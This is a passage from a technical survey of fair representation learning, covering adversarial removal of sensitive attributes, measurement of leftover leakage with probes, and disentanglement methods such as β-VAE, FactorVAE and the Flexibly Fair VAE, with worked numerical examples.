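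Their model adds a fourth network, a decoder that rebuilds X from Z. If hiding S were the only goal, the encoder could output the same Z for everybody, which would hide S but be useless. Predicting the label prevents this for one task, and rebuilding X keeps information that other tasks might need.

They proved that the gap in positive rates between two groups can't exceed half the H-divergence, which is approximately 2 × (1 − 2ε), where ε is the best adversary's error rate. In the 80/20 example, ε is 0.2, so the gap can't exceed 0.6. A head that outputs Z reaches this limit, with 80% positive in one group and 20% in the other.

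They tested the models on the Adult data, the 1994 American census records described earlier, and on hospital records of diabetic patients, where the task was to predict readmission and S was race. They scored each model by its accuracy minus t times the gap in positive rates, for values of t from 0 to 3. The adversarial model scored higher than the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues at every value of t on both datasets, and the difference was statistically significant for most values of t.

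The same set-up can remove a variable from an image instead of a representation. Edwards and Storkey printed text at random places on photographs of faces, and trained the adversary to tell whether the reconstructed photograph had text on it. The model learned to replace the words with plausible skin and hair without seeing any photograph both with and without text.

### LAFTR

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) keeps this architecture but replaces the adversary's loss. In this method, LAFTR, the adversary's score is its average accuracy on one group plus its average accuracy on the other, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect adversary scores 1.

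No head can have a parity gap larger than the best adversary's score. Suppose a head approves 70% of men and 40% of women. An adversary could copy the head and answer "man" for each approval and "woman" for each refusal. It would be right for 70% of the men and 60% of the women, and score 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3, which equals the parity gap. The best adversary scores at least as high. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the label, and the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates cannot exceed the best adversary's score.

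Madras and colleagues argue that cross-entropy can miss such gaps when one group is small. In their example, 95% of people belong to group 0, and Z equals 1 for 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. Most people with Z = 1 still belong to group 0, so an adversary trained with cross-entropy that must pick a group will predict group 0 for everyone. Z then appears to carry no information about group, yet a head that outputs Z has a parity gap of 37 percentage points. LAFTR's adversary scores 0.368, which is the true gap.

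In practice the encoder's gradients come from the adversary's probabilities, not its forced choices, so cross-entropy reflects the difference, but weakly. Z contains 0.05 bits of information about S in this example, and would contain 0.17 bits if the groups were the same size.

On the Adult data, with sex as S, Madras and colleagues trained an encoder, froze it, and then trained a classifier on Z to predict high income with no fairness constraint, as an outside company indifferent to fairness might. They repeated this with three versions of the loss, each designed for a different fairness criterion. When the fairness gap was small, each version gave the highest accuracy when fairness was measured by its own criterion, and LAFTR also beat Edwards and Storkey's cross-entropy loss on demographic parity. At larger gaps the advantage was uneven, which they blame on unstable training.

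In a later comparison on the Adult data, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, trained two cross-entropy adversaries, one for high earners and one for everyone else, and got a smaller equalised odds gap than LAFTR. They credit both the second adversary and the statistical efficiency of cross-entropy. Madras and colleagues concede that LAFTR's loss can be hard to optimise with gradients. LAFTR's guarantee concerns the best possible adversary, so a loss that better trains the adversary actually used may be more useful than one that gives a tighter bound.

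### Reusing the representation for new labels

LAFTR's main appeal is that its encoder can be reused to predict new labels. Madras and colleagues tested this on insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with S indicating whether the patient was over 70. They trained the encoder to rebuild the records while hiding S from an adversary that also received a measure of the patient's risk of death. They gave the label head no weight because this worked better. They then froze the encoder and trained new classifiers for ten labels that had not been used to train it, such as whether the patient had claimed for a given type of illness that year.

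LAFTR had the smallest equalised odds gap (again the sum of the two differences in error rates) on seven of the ten tasks. Its average gap across all ten was 0.16, compared with 0.26 for classifiers trained directly on the records. It lost only slightly more accuracy than the other transferred representations.

Two of those other representations came from models trained for fairness with a penalty or an adversary that used only the predictions for the original task. Their average gaps on the new tasks were 0.23 and 0.25, hardly better than with no fairness training. Fairness carried over to the new tasks only when the adversary received Z itself as input. LAFTR's Z still contained some information about age, since a newly trained classifier could predict it slightly better than by always guessing the larger group.

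### Choosing λ

Papers use very different values of λ. Xie and colleagues set it to 1 for credit ratings, 2 for faces and 8 for translation, and Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1,000. These values are not comparable, because the effect of λ depends on how large the two losses are and on how closely S is related to Y.

Fairness researchers usually train a model at each of many values of λ, the adversary's weight, and plot accuracy against the gap between groups on held-out data. Edwards and Storkey found that the parity gap fell roughly linearly as they raised the adversary's share of the total weight, then changed little with further increases. Zhao and colleagues also tried to equalise overall error rates between men and women. Their full method, which gives the error rates for high and low earners equal weight, needed a λ of 1,000 to bring the gap in overall error rates close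 to zero on the Adult data, and it lost accuracy. The competing methods left a gap of about 12 percentage points.

In domain adaptation, developers have no target labels to check accuracy against, so Ganin and colleagues chose λ by *reverse validation*. For each λ, they trained a model on labelled images from A and unlabelled images from B, and used it to label B's images. Then they trained a second model on B's images with these machine-made labels, adapting it to A, and measured its error on held-out images from A, whose true labels they had. They kept the λ with the lowest error.

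They also vary λ during training. At the start, the adversary has learned little and its gradients are mostly noise, so λ begins at 0 and rises to 1 according to

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point. The schedule applies only to the encoder, while the adversary learns at full speed throughout.

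### Why training is unstable

The mutual-information argument assumes that the adversary is optimal after every change to the encoder, but in practice the two are trained together. Edwards and Storkey found that the encoder's gradients become weak if the adversary is too good and uninformative if it is too poor. They weaken because they are proportional to the adversary's error, so when the adversary correctly gives hospital A a probability of 0.999, the encoder receives almost no gradient. Edwards and Storkey sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90% and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%.

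Even when the encoder and adversary are well balanced, they can cycle without settling. Let x be the amount by which the encoder shifts hospital A's images above B's, and y the weight that the adversary puts on this shift. The encoder lowers the product x × y, and the adversary raises it. If x is positive, the adversary learns to classify high values as A. The encoder then pushes x below zero, and the adversary has to reverse its rule. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, but with a step size of 0.1 the pair moves about 0.5% further away from it at each step, and is 64% further away after a hundred steps.

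*Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) analysed the full game with all three networks as players. It proved that gradient descent with a reversal layer can lose its guarantee of settling at an equilibrium if the learning rate is too high. The paper instead uses a Runge-Kutta method, a standard tool for solving differential equations. The simplest kind takes a trial half-step, measures the gradients there, and uses them for the real step. In the toy game, this cuts the drift after a hundred steps from 64% to about 0.1%. On real adaptation tasks, the method improved results by up to 3.5% in less than half the training iterations, although each iteration needs at least two gradient computations.

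An encoder trained to raise the adversary's loss can do so by making A's images look like B's to the current adversary, and B's like A's. The adversary is then always wrong, so reversing its answers reveals each person's group. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) instead trains the encoder to push the adversary's output towards equal probabilities for every group. This *maximum-entropy* step does not use S, so the encoder can also learn from people with no recorded S.

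If the adversary were always optimal, the usual goal and the maximum-entropy goal would be identical, because the average entropy of p(S|Z) is H(S|Z). The difference matters only while the adversary is not optimal. In a toy version with one weight per network and the head's weight fixed at zero, the weights circled the equilibrium under the usual goal and converged under the maximum-entropy goal.

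Roy and Boddeti's results on real data are mixed. For faces lit from five directions, a new classifier trained on the frozen Z identified the direction 57% of the time with the usual goal and 40% with theirs, while accuracy at recognising the person was 89% with both. On the Adult data, a new classifier predicted sex with 67.7% accuracy with the usual goal and 65.5% with theirs. Always guessing "man" would be right about 67% of the time, so the difference is little evidence that their goal removes more information about sex.

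Recent papers study the stability of adversarial training. *FAST-CAD* (2025), which uses a domain adversary to make stroke diagnosis fairer, proves that training converges if the gradients stay bounded and the step sizes shrink at set rates. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) includes domain-invariant learning in a class of games that are simple in terms of the networks' outputs but not their weights, and uses this structure to analyse convergence. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) traces the oscillations to the curvature of the loss and adds a feedback controller to the gradients. It proves that training then settles if it starts close enough to an equilibrium.

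Convergence does not guarantee that the encoder has removed S, because it learns to defeat one particular adversary. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger adversary may still recover some of the information about S that a weak one missed.

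## How much of the variable is left afterwards?

Even if the adversary ends training at chance, a different classifier may still predict S from Z. *Leakage* is the information about S that a probe can recover from the frozen encoder's output. The adversary's score often underestimates it.

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The best possible adversary has an average loss of H(S|Z), so any real adversary's loss is at least that high. Subtracting the real loss from H(S) therefore gives an estimate of I(Z;S) that can be too low but never too high. The encoder learns to lower this estimate, which it can do by discarding information about S or by keeping the information in a form the adversary cannot use. The training loss does not distinguish between the two.

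Suppose Z is a single number and two hospitals, A and B, supply equal numbers of images. Every image from A gets Z = 0, while half of B's images get −1 and half get +1. The adversary is a logistic regression, so its predicted probability cannot switch between rising and falling as Z increases. Its best option is to output one half for every image, which gives a loss of 1 bit, the same as guessing, and an estimated leakage of zero. But Z is zero only for images from A, so it identifies the hospital with certainty and the true leakage is 1 bit.

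A more flexible adversary would catch this, but it would still have to keep up with an encoder that changes at every step. A probe avoids that problem, but its score is still only a lower bound on the true leakage, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) makes the same objection to fairness claims based on one particular learner's failure to discriminate.

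### Race, gender and age in tweets

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) is the best-known test. A small recurrent network turned each tweet into a vector, and a head used the vector to predict either the tweet's mood or whether it mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg took the mood labels from the tweets' emojis, which they deleted from the text. S was the author's race, gender or age group, with race estimated from dialect and location. They balanced the data so that guessing was right half the time.

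On the mood task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 passes through the data, which is about chance. A probe of the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. (The paper's summary of results gives a gap of 5.0 points, which implies 51% for the adversary, also about chance.) The table shows the probe's accuracy, in per cent, for all four combinations tested.

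| Task | S | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention of a user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention of a user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention of a user | Age group | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed very little of the information about gender and age, although the adversary's accuracy was within about half a percentage point of 50%. Anyone who looked only at that accuracy would have concluded that the information about gender had been removed.

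A probe predicted race with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training. Probes also beat chance on held-out portions of the training tweets, so overfitting does not explain the gap.

An accuracy of 56% is an average, and race can be much easier to predict from some tweets than from others. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the mood experiment ten times and trained a probe each time. On 776 of the 10,000 development tweets, at least nine of the ten probes were right. If every probe had an independent 56% chance on every tweet, the expected number would be about 270. So the encoder probably hid race well for most authors and poorly for some. The tweets on which the probes agreed contained rarer words than those on which they split evenly, and Elazar and Goldberg suspect that rare words got too few training updates for the encoder to remove their association with race.

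They then tried to strengthen the adversary, with mixed success:

- **Size.** Widening the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 never helped on the mood task. For gender, the widest version cut the probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%.
- **Weight.** Raising λ from 1 to 5 cut the probe's accuracy on age from 57.3% to 53.2%, at a cost of 3.5 points on the main task. On the mood task the same λ reduced the head to coin-flipping.
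- **Number.** Two adversaries on the mood task did worse than one (57.4%), and five did better (54.8%). With ten, the main task would not train at all.

When the data was skewed so that mood correlated with race, wider adversaries left more leakage than the standard one. A probe scored 60.6% with the standard adversary and 63.8% to 69.4% with the wider ones. No setting removed race, gender or age completely, and none was best in every case.

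### Faces, medical records and mice

Some early reports of low leakage came from weak probes. Xie and colleagues tested their adversarial method with logistic regression, a simpler model than the adversary. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, used a probe with the same design as the adversary and found much more leakage. On medical records, a probe identified a patient's age band 32.5% of the time without any removal and 32.0% after adversarial training, compared with 16.0% for guessing.

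They also strengthened the probe. They trained a separate network to predict S directly from the raw inputs, then trained a translator to imitate that network's features from the cleaned Z, and ran the probe on the translator's output. On photographs of places, where the main task was to tell indoors from outdoors, this raised the probe's accuracy at identifying the exact type of scene from 12.6% to 19.7%.

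An adversary also cannot remove a distinction that the training data does not contain. Song and Shmatikov trained networks to recognise gender using faces of only one race. Probes on these networks distinguished four races with 61% to 62% accuracy, far above the 42.5% expected from guessing and nearly as high as when the training faces were of several races.

The problem persists in recent work. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, predict the age of mice from gene activity. They want Z to contain no information about the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform or the source study. To make the adversary strong, they gave it several layers and updated it five times for every two updates of the encoder. During training the adversary's loss rose and levelled off, as it should when the encoder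 succeeds in hiding the variables. A logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about them. Its accuracy mostly fell as λ rose, though not steadily.

Paul and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage to the adversary's limited capacity and to correlations between the variables and age. Limited capacity cannot fully explain it, because a logistic regression is much simpler than their adversary. Their model selection may also have contributed, since they kept the version that predicted age with the lowest error, regardless of its leakage.

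### Can a deterministic network remove anything?

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, argue that information about S remains partly because of how ordinary networks are built. If every layer sends different inputs to different outputs and adds no randomness, each Z comes from exactly one X. Then I(Z;S) = I(X;S), and training cannot remove any information about S. Common activation functions such as the sigmoid are one-to-one in this sense.

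The theorem does not cover networks that add noise, round Z coarsely, or use the popular ReLU activation, which turns every negative number into zero. It also requires weights that keep different inputs apart, which excludes a layer that multiplies a column by exactly zero. Most importantly, it concerns how much information Z carries about S, not how easy that information is to extract. An encoder can shrink the difference between men and women to the sixth decimal place without changing I(Z;S). Many probes will then miss the difference, though one that first rescales its inputs may still find it.

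Cerrato and colleagues measured what probes recover in practice from eight methods on six datasets. Automated software searched for the best probe in each case, which took about 110,000 runs. Their weight γ runs from 0 (only accuracy counts) to 1 (only invariance counts). Four methods still leaked at many or all settings: adversarial training with gradient reversal, the 2013 prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, one based on invertible networks, and Deep Domain Confusion, which matches the average features of the two groups. All four are deterministic. The other four add noise or round Z to a few values, and probes on them fell to chance at high γ. Part of that success is easy to achieve, since at γ = 1 the loss ignores the label and an encoder that outputs pure noise is optimal. A ReLU version of the adversarial method also leaked, even though the theorem does not cover it.

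Methods that left S predictable from Z often still produced fair decisions. In predicting reoffending from records of American defendants, the adversarial method gave one of the best combinations of accuracy and equal treatment, yet probes could still predict S from its Z. To explain this, Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when S and Y are correlated, a weak classifier treats the groups similarly because it separates people poorly.

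### Matching distributions

Comparing the groups' distributions of Z directly avoids depending on an adversary. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) averages a fixed collection of functions of Z within each group and measures how far apart the averages are. Louizos and colleagues added it as a penalty to a variational autoencoder in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*.

The choice of functions determines which differences the penalty can detect. In the example with hospital B at −1 and +1, comparing only the average of Z gives a distance of zero, because both hospitals average 0. The usual choice, a Gaussian kernel, in effect compares the averages of infinitely many smooth functions, and with a width of 1 it gives a squared distance of about 0.35. If the MMD with this kernel is exactly zero, the distributions are identical and no probe can tell the hospitals apart. A small but positive MMD limits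 only probes whose output changes smoothly with Z. A probe whose output jumps sharply between nearby values may still tell the hospitals apart.

In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018), a logistic regression reproduced the low leakage that Louizos and colleagues had reported, but stronger probes recovered more information. On the 1994 census records, a probe recovered sex from the fair autoencoder's Z with 88.2% accuracy, against 67.5% for always guessing the larger group. The adversarial method of Xie and colleagues was no better, with a probe accuracy of 88.8%.

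### An upper bound without an adversary

Moyer and colleagues replace the adversary with a *decoder*, a network that rebuilds X from Z and S together. Since Z depends only on X, the information it holds about S satisfies

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + H(X|Z,S).

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains when Z and S are both known. Any decoder's reconstruction loss is at least this large, so replacing the term with that loss can overestimate the information Z holds about S but never underestimate it. Suppose a record has 10 bits of uncertainty once sex is known, Z carries 6 bits about the record, and the decoder's loss is 4.3 bits. Z then holds at most 6 − 10 + 4.3 = 0.3 bits about sex, regardless of the probe used.

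Training penalises every bit of information that Z carries about X, but gives the decoder S without penalty. Keeping information about S in Z therefore increases the penalty and does not help the reconstruction. The encoder has to add noise, so the theorem of Cerrato and colleagues does not cover it. S is needed only during training.

The bound holds in principle against all probes, but its value depends on H(X|S), which nobody knows for X-rays or census records. Training can ignore this term because it is constant, but without it a developer cannot calculate how many bits of information about S remain. On the census data, a probe recovered sex with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 88% for the two rival methods, but this was still ten points above guessing. Accuracy on income was as good as the fair autoencoder's.

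Song and Shmatikov compared this approach with adversarial training. The table gives a probe's accuracy at predicting S, in per cent.

| Data | S | Guessing | No removal | Adversary | Moyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of places | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Faces of celebrities | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Faces | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
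| Medical records | Age band | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |

The upper bound usually leaves less leakage, and for these four it lowered main-task accuracy by at most about two points. It did badly on a harder problem, recognising people in photo albums while hiding whether two faces came from the same picture. Recognition accuracy fell from 77.3% to 29.6%, and a probe was still right about whether the faces shared a picture 82.0% of the time, against 68.5% for guessing. Raising the weight on I(Z;S) often stopped the main task from training without reducing the leakage, apparently because the reconstruction loss dominated the other terms.

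### Fair normalising flows

A *normalising flow* is an invertible network that lets developers calculate exactly how likely each output is, provided that they know how likely each input was. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2022) train a separate flow for each group to make the two output distributions as similar as possible. Because both probabilities are known at every value of Z, developers can calculate the success rate of the best possible adversary without training one. That adversary picks the group that makes the observed Z more likely, and no probe or head that uses Z can identify the group more often.

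Cerrato and colleagues' theorem does not apply here, although each flow is one-to-one, because the encoder uses a different flow for each group and can send a man and a woman to the same Z. As Cerrato and colleagues note, the encoder therefore needs to know S for every new person. The guarantee is also only as good as the estimate of how likely the inputs are. Making that estimate is feasible for a table with a few columns but very hard for X-rays. Cerrato and colleagues tested a different flow that does not need S for new people. It funnels the information about S into one coordinate and sets that coordinate to zero, but it still leaked information about S on all six datasets.

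### Linear concept erasure

*Linear concept erasure* edits the output of an already trained encoder. Iterative null-space projection trains a linear classifier to predict S, deletes the direction in Z that the classifier used, and repeats. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) needs only one step, using a formula that changes Z as little as possible. It relies on the result that a linear probe trained with a standard loss can predict S no better than by ignoring Z if, and only if, the average Z is the same in every group.

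The guarantee covers only linear probes. In the example of the two hospitals, both averages are already zero, so LEACE would change nothing and a non-linear probe could still identify the hospital perfectly. The same can happen with real features. After Askari and Golnari's linear erasure on X-rays, a small neural network still recovered sex almost perfectly. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* that null-space projection on tweets lowered a non-linear probe's accuracy at predicting race only from 87.9% to 86.7%.

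If the groups have equal averages, a linear head, which is the usual kind, gives every group the same average score. But different shares of each group can still score above a threshold. For example, a head that flags every image with Z above 0.5 would flag half of hospital B's patients and none of A's.

### Guarantees with a stated confidence

A developer may want a checkable guarantee, for example that no later classifier will approve men and women at rates more than 8 percentage points apart. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer set both this limit, ε, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ.

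The FRG method holds back a tenth of the training data. It trains an encoder on the rest, then trains a fresh adversary to produce the largest possible gap between the groups. The adversary classifies the held-back people, and a standard statistical test turns its results into an upper limit on the gap. If the limit is at most ε, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It does not try a second encoder on the same held-back data, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

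With δ = 0.1, FRG kept the gap within ε in at least 90% of runs on three datasets, and it returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. LAFTR and the conditional adversaries of Zhao and colleagues met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. Moyer and colleagues' method usually met the limit on two of the datasets, but with lower accuracy than FRG.

The guarantee covers any later classifier, but its proof assumes the best possible adversary. In practice the adversary is a trained network, so the old weakness remains, though it is milder because the encoder is frozen and the data are held out. A stronger probe could still produce a gap wider than ε. FARE, an earlier method, avoids the assumption by allowing Z only a limited number of values. One can then count the men and women at each value, and the best adversary picks the larger group. However, FARE's certificates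 are loose, and were often several times larger than the gap that Luo and colleagues wanted.

Both methods also assume that new people come from the same population as the training data. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable, because nobody can guarantee that a representation is fair without access to the distribution of the people it will be used on. In university admissions, that distribution can change from one year to the next.

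### Does leakage matter if the classifier ignores it?

Glocker and colleagues point out that a prediction head need not use everything in Z, and this also applies to whatever is left of the variable after removal. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) go further and ask whether medical imaging models should have to remove demographic information at all.

The answer depends partly on who receives Z. If a regulator publishes Z, as Zemel and colleagues imagined, any leftover information about sex is available to every company that trains a head on Z, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that users with more powerful models than the one used for the removal may recover it. Leakage is the right thing to measure in this case, and it should be measured with the strongest available probe.

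When a hospital keeps the encoder and uses a single fixed head, leakage limits how unequal the head's predictions could be but does not determine how unequal they are. Shen and colleagues compared eight training methods on tweets and short biographies, scoring fairness by how similar the true positive rates were across groups. One method gives the model each person's group, so a probe could recover race from its Z 100% of the time. Its fairness score on tweets was still 90.1, against 61.2 for ordinary training. On biographies, Shen and colleagues' own method had the lowest leakage and a slightly worse fairness score than ordinary training. Across methods, the correlation between low leakage and fair predictions was 0.07 on tweets and −0.22 on biographies.

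Those correlations are imprecise because they rest on a handful of methods. *Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (2022) found the opposite on tabular data, where models that leaked more also discriminated more. The disagreement may come from the choice of methods, since a model that uses race to even out its errors will, by design, leak more while discriminating less. That one model shows that a high probe score does not imply unfair predictions.

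Developers with a fixed head can test whether it uses S, by training the probe on the model's outputs instead of on Z. Wang and colleagues did this with a network that lists the objects in everyday photographs. From the list alone, a probe guessed the gender of the person in the picture with 70.5% accuracy. Some of this accuracy is legitimate, because certain objects do appear more often with women or with men. But if the network had been equally accurate and made its mistakes at random, the probe would have reached only 60.5%. Balancing the training photographs so that each object appeared equally often with men and women did not close the gap (63.2% against 52.9%). Wang and colleagues think that unlabelled details are responsible. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men, a network can learn to associate children with cooking and then predict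 cooking too often in pictures of women.

A clean result from this test holds only for the head that developers tested. If they retrain the head on the same Z for a new disease or a new hospital, it may use information that the old head ignored.

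## How does disentanglement isolate a variable?

Disentanglement aims to confine S to known coordinates of Z, so that developers can withhold those coordinates from the head. Most methods for doing this extend the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced for other purposes in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*.

### The variational autoencoder

A VAE has an encoder that turns X into Z and a decoder that rebuilds X from Z. For each coordinate of Z, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single number. The network computes the coordinate as μ + σ × ε, where ε is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Because the noise comes from outside the encoder, the training software can still calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the loss and train the encoder with ordinary gradients.

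Training maximises

average log p(X|Z) − KL(q(Z|X) ‖ p(Z)).

The first part measures reconstruction, since p(X|Z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the true image. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q(Z|X), the encoder's distribution for this image, and the *prior* p(Z), in which every coordinate is an independent standard normal. The whole expression never exceeds the log-probability that the model assigns to X, so raising it tends to make the model fit the data better.

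For one coordinate, the second part equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero if the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but then the coordinate is pure noise. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, it is about 2.3. The encoder therefore stores information in a coordinate only if this improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds.

### The beta weight and total correlation

The prior's coordinates are independent, so the second part also weakly pushes the coordinates of Z towards independence. Irina Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind strengthened this effect by multiplying the second part by a weight β greater than 1, and called the result β-VAE.

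As β rises, the reconstructions get worse. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain why by splitting the average penalty into two terms:

I(X;Z) + KL(q(Z) ‖ p(Z)).

Here q(Z) is the distribution of Z over the whole dataset. Penalising KL(q(Z) ‖ p(Z)) encourages independent coordinates, but a large β also penalises I(X;Z), the information Z carries about the image, which the decoder needs. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) reduce this loss of information by gradually raising how much information Z may carry during training.

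Kim and Mnih leave the original penalty alone and add one for dependence only, the *total correlation*:

KL(q(Z) ‖ q(Z₁) × q(Z₂) × … ).

Total correlation measures how far the distribution of Z is from the one it would have if each coordinate kept its own spread of values but varied independently of the others. Suppose Z has two yes-or-no coordinates, each "yes" for half the images. If they always agree, the total correlation is 1 bit. If they agree for 80% of images, it is 0.28 bits, and if they agree only by chance, it is zero.

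Computing the total correlation directly would require a pass through the entire dataset at every step, so Kim and Mnih estimate it by shuffling. They encode a batch of 64 images as ten coordinates each, then shuffle the values of each coordinate separately among the images. This keeps each coordinate's values but removes the dependence between coordinates. Another network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones. If D is the probability it gives to "real", the average of log(D/(1 − D)) over the real codes estimates the total correlation. The encoder is trained to lower this estimate. Their method, FactorVAE, separated factors better than β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality.

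A low total correlation is not enough, because an encoder that ignores the image and outputs pure noise has a total correlation of zero. The penalty is also computed on the noisy samples of Z, whereas developers often give a later classifier the noise-free means. Suppose two coordinates have identical means, which vary across images with a variance of 0.1, and each adds its own noise with a variance of 0.9. The samples have a correlation of only 0.1, so the penalty is almost zero even though the means are identical. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2020) proves that for normal distributions the total correlation of the means can be arbitrarily high while that of the samples stays bounded.

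An independence penalty does not determine which coordinate will encode the patient's sex, and without labels or further assumptions, no method can guarantee that any single coordinate will encode it.

### The Flexibly Fair VAE

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, aimed for a Z without S. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, instead use labels for several sensitive attributes, S₁, S₂ and so on, to assign each one its own coordinate. Their model, the *Flexibly Fair VAE* (FFVAE), divides Z into b, which has one coordinate bⱼ for each attribute Sⱼ, and z (lower case), which holds everything else. Training maximises

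log p(X|z,b) + α log p(S|b) − γ KL(q(z,b) ‖ q(z) × q(b₁) × q(b₂) × … ) − KL(q(z,b|X) ‖ p(z,b)),

averaged over the data. The four terms do different jobs:

- **Reconstruction.** The decoder must rebuild X from z and b together.
- **Prediction.** Each bⱼ must predict Sⱼ. The model uses bⱼ directly as the log-odds, so the predicted probability that Sⱼ = 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−bⱼ)), which is 0.88 when bⱼ = 2. This needs no extra weights, and α sets how much it counts.
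- **Independence.** This is total correlation with a coarser division. Each bⱼ must be independent of the other b coordinates and of z, but the coordinates inside z may depend on one another, since nobody plans to delete them one at a time. The weight is γ.
- **Prior.** This is the usual VAE penalty, which pulls z towards a standard normal. The prior on b is uniform and favours no value.

Isolating the patient's sex requires both the prediction term and the independence term. If b₁ identifies sex with certainty and the rest of the code is independent of b₁, then the rest contains no information about sex. If b₁ is an imperfect guide to sex, the rest of the code can still contain up to H(S₁|b₁), the uncertainty about sex that remains once b₁ is known. When b₁ predicts sex with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, that limit is 0.47 bits, nearly half of the 1 bit needed to specify sex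 when both sexes are equally common.

### Deleting a coordinate

To get demographic parity for sex, a developer deletes b₁ and trains the head on the remaining coordinates, or replaces b₁ with random noise to keep the number of inputs the same. If the training goals hold exactly, no head that uses the remaining coordinates can approve men and women at different rates. The encoder needs labels for S during training but not for new people.

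Deleting several coordinates ensures parity across combinations of attributes, which parity for each attribute alone does not guarantee. Suppose a lender approves 20% of Black women, 60% of Black men, 60% of white women and 20% of white men, and the four groups are equally large. Each sex and each race has a 40% approval rate, but Black women are approved at a third of the rate of Black men. If the developer deletes both b₁ (sex) and b₂ (race), the remaining code is independent of the two attributes together, so all four groups have the same approval rate.

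With an adversarial method such as LAFTR, users must choose before training which attribute to hide. With FFVAE, they list candidate attributes before training and can then remove any subset of them. With three attributes, a single encoder gives seven different cleaned versions of Z. To remove an attribute that was not on the list, users still have to train a new encoder.

### The adversary inside the method

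Creager and colleagues estimate the independence term with Kim and Mnih's shuffling method, so FFVAE also contains an adversary. The adversary learns to distinguish real codes from codes whose b coordinates have been shuffled between people, while the encoder learns to make the two look alike. This adversary never predicts S, unlike the one in domain-adversarial training, but a score at chance proves just as little about independence.

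Adversarial training is easier here because the code is short (ten numbers in Kim and Mnih's example). The distributions of real and shuffled codes therefore overlap, and a strong adversary does not destabilise training. Creager and colleagues found that updating the adversary and the encoder in turn, one step each, was stable enough. But the adversary did not scale to larger photographs, so they switched to an estimate of total correlation that works without an adversary but is biased.

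### Two cases worked by hand

Suppose a dataset contains X-rays of 400 patients, half of them women. Each X-ray shows whether the lung is clouded, which in this example always means pneumonia, and whether the body frame is male or female.

In the independent case, 40% of the women and 40% of the men have pneumonia. The encoder can put the frame in b and the clouding in z. The decoder can then rebuild the image, b predicts sex perfectly, and z is independent of b. After b is deleted, a head that uses z classifies every patient correctly and flags 40% of each sex, so removing S does not reduce accuracy.

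In the correlated case, 20% of the women (40) and 60% of the men (120) have pneumonia. If z still encodes the clouding, it is no longer independent of b, and their mutual information is 0.12 bits. A head that uses z still diagnoses every patient correctly, but it flags 20% of women and 60% of men. A probe that guesses "man" when the lung is clouded and "woman" otherwise identifies the patient's sex 70% of the time.

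A code can satisfy every term of the objective even here. It gives z three levels, and the encoder randomly assigns the 120 ill men to levels 1 and 2 in the proportions shown.

| | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 ill | 80 healthy | 80 healthy |
| Men | 40 ill | 80 ill | 80 healthy |

Every level of z contains as many women as men, so z carries no information about sex. Together, z and the patient's sex, b, still determine the diagnosis exactly, because level 2 means "healthy" for a woman and "ill" for a man. So z records where patients stand relative to others of their own sex.

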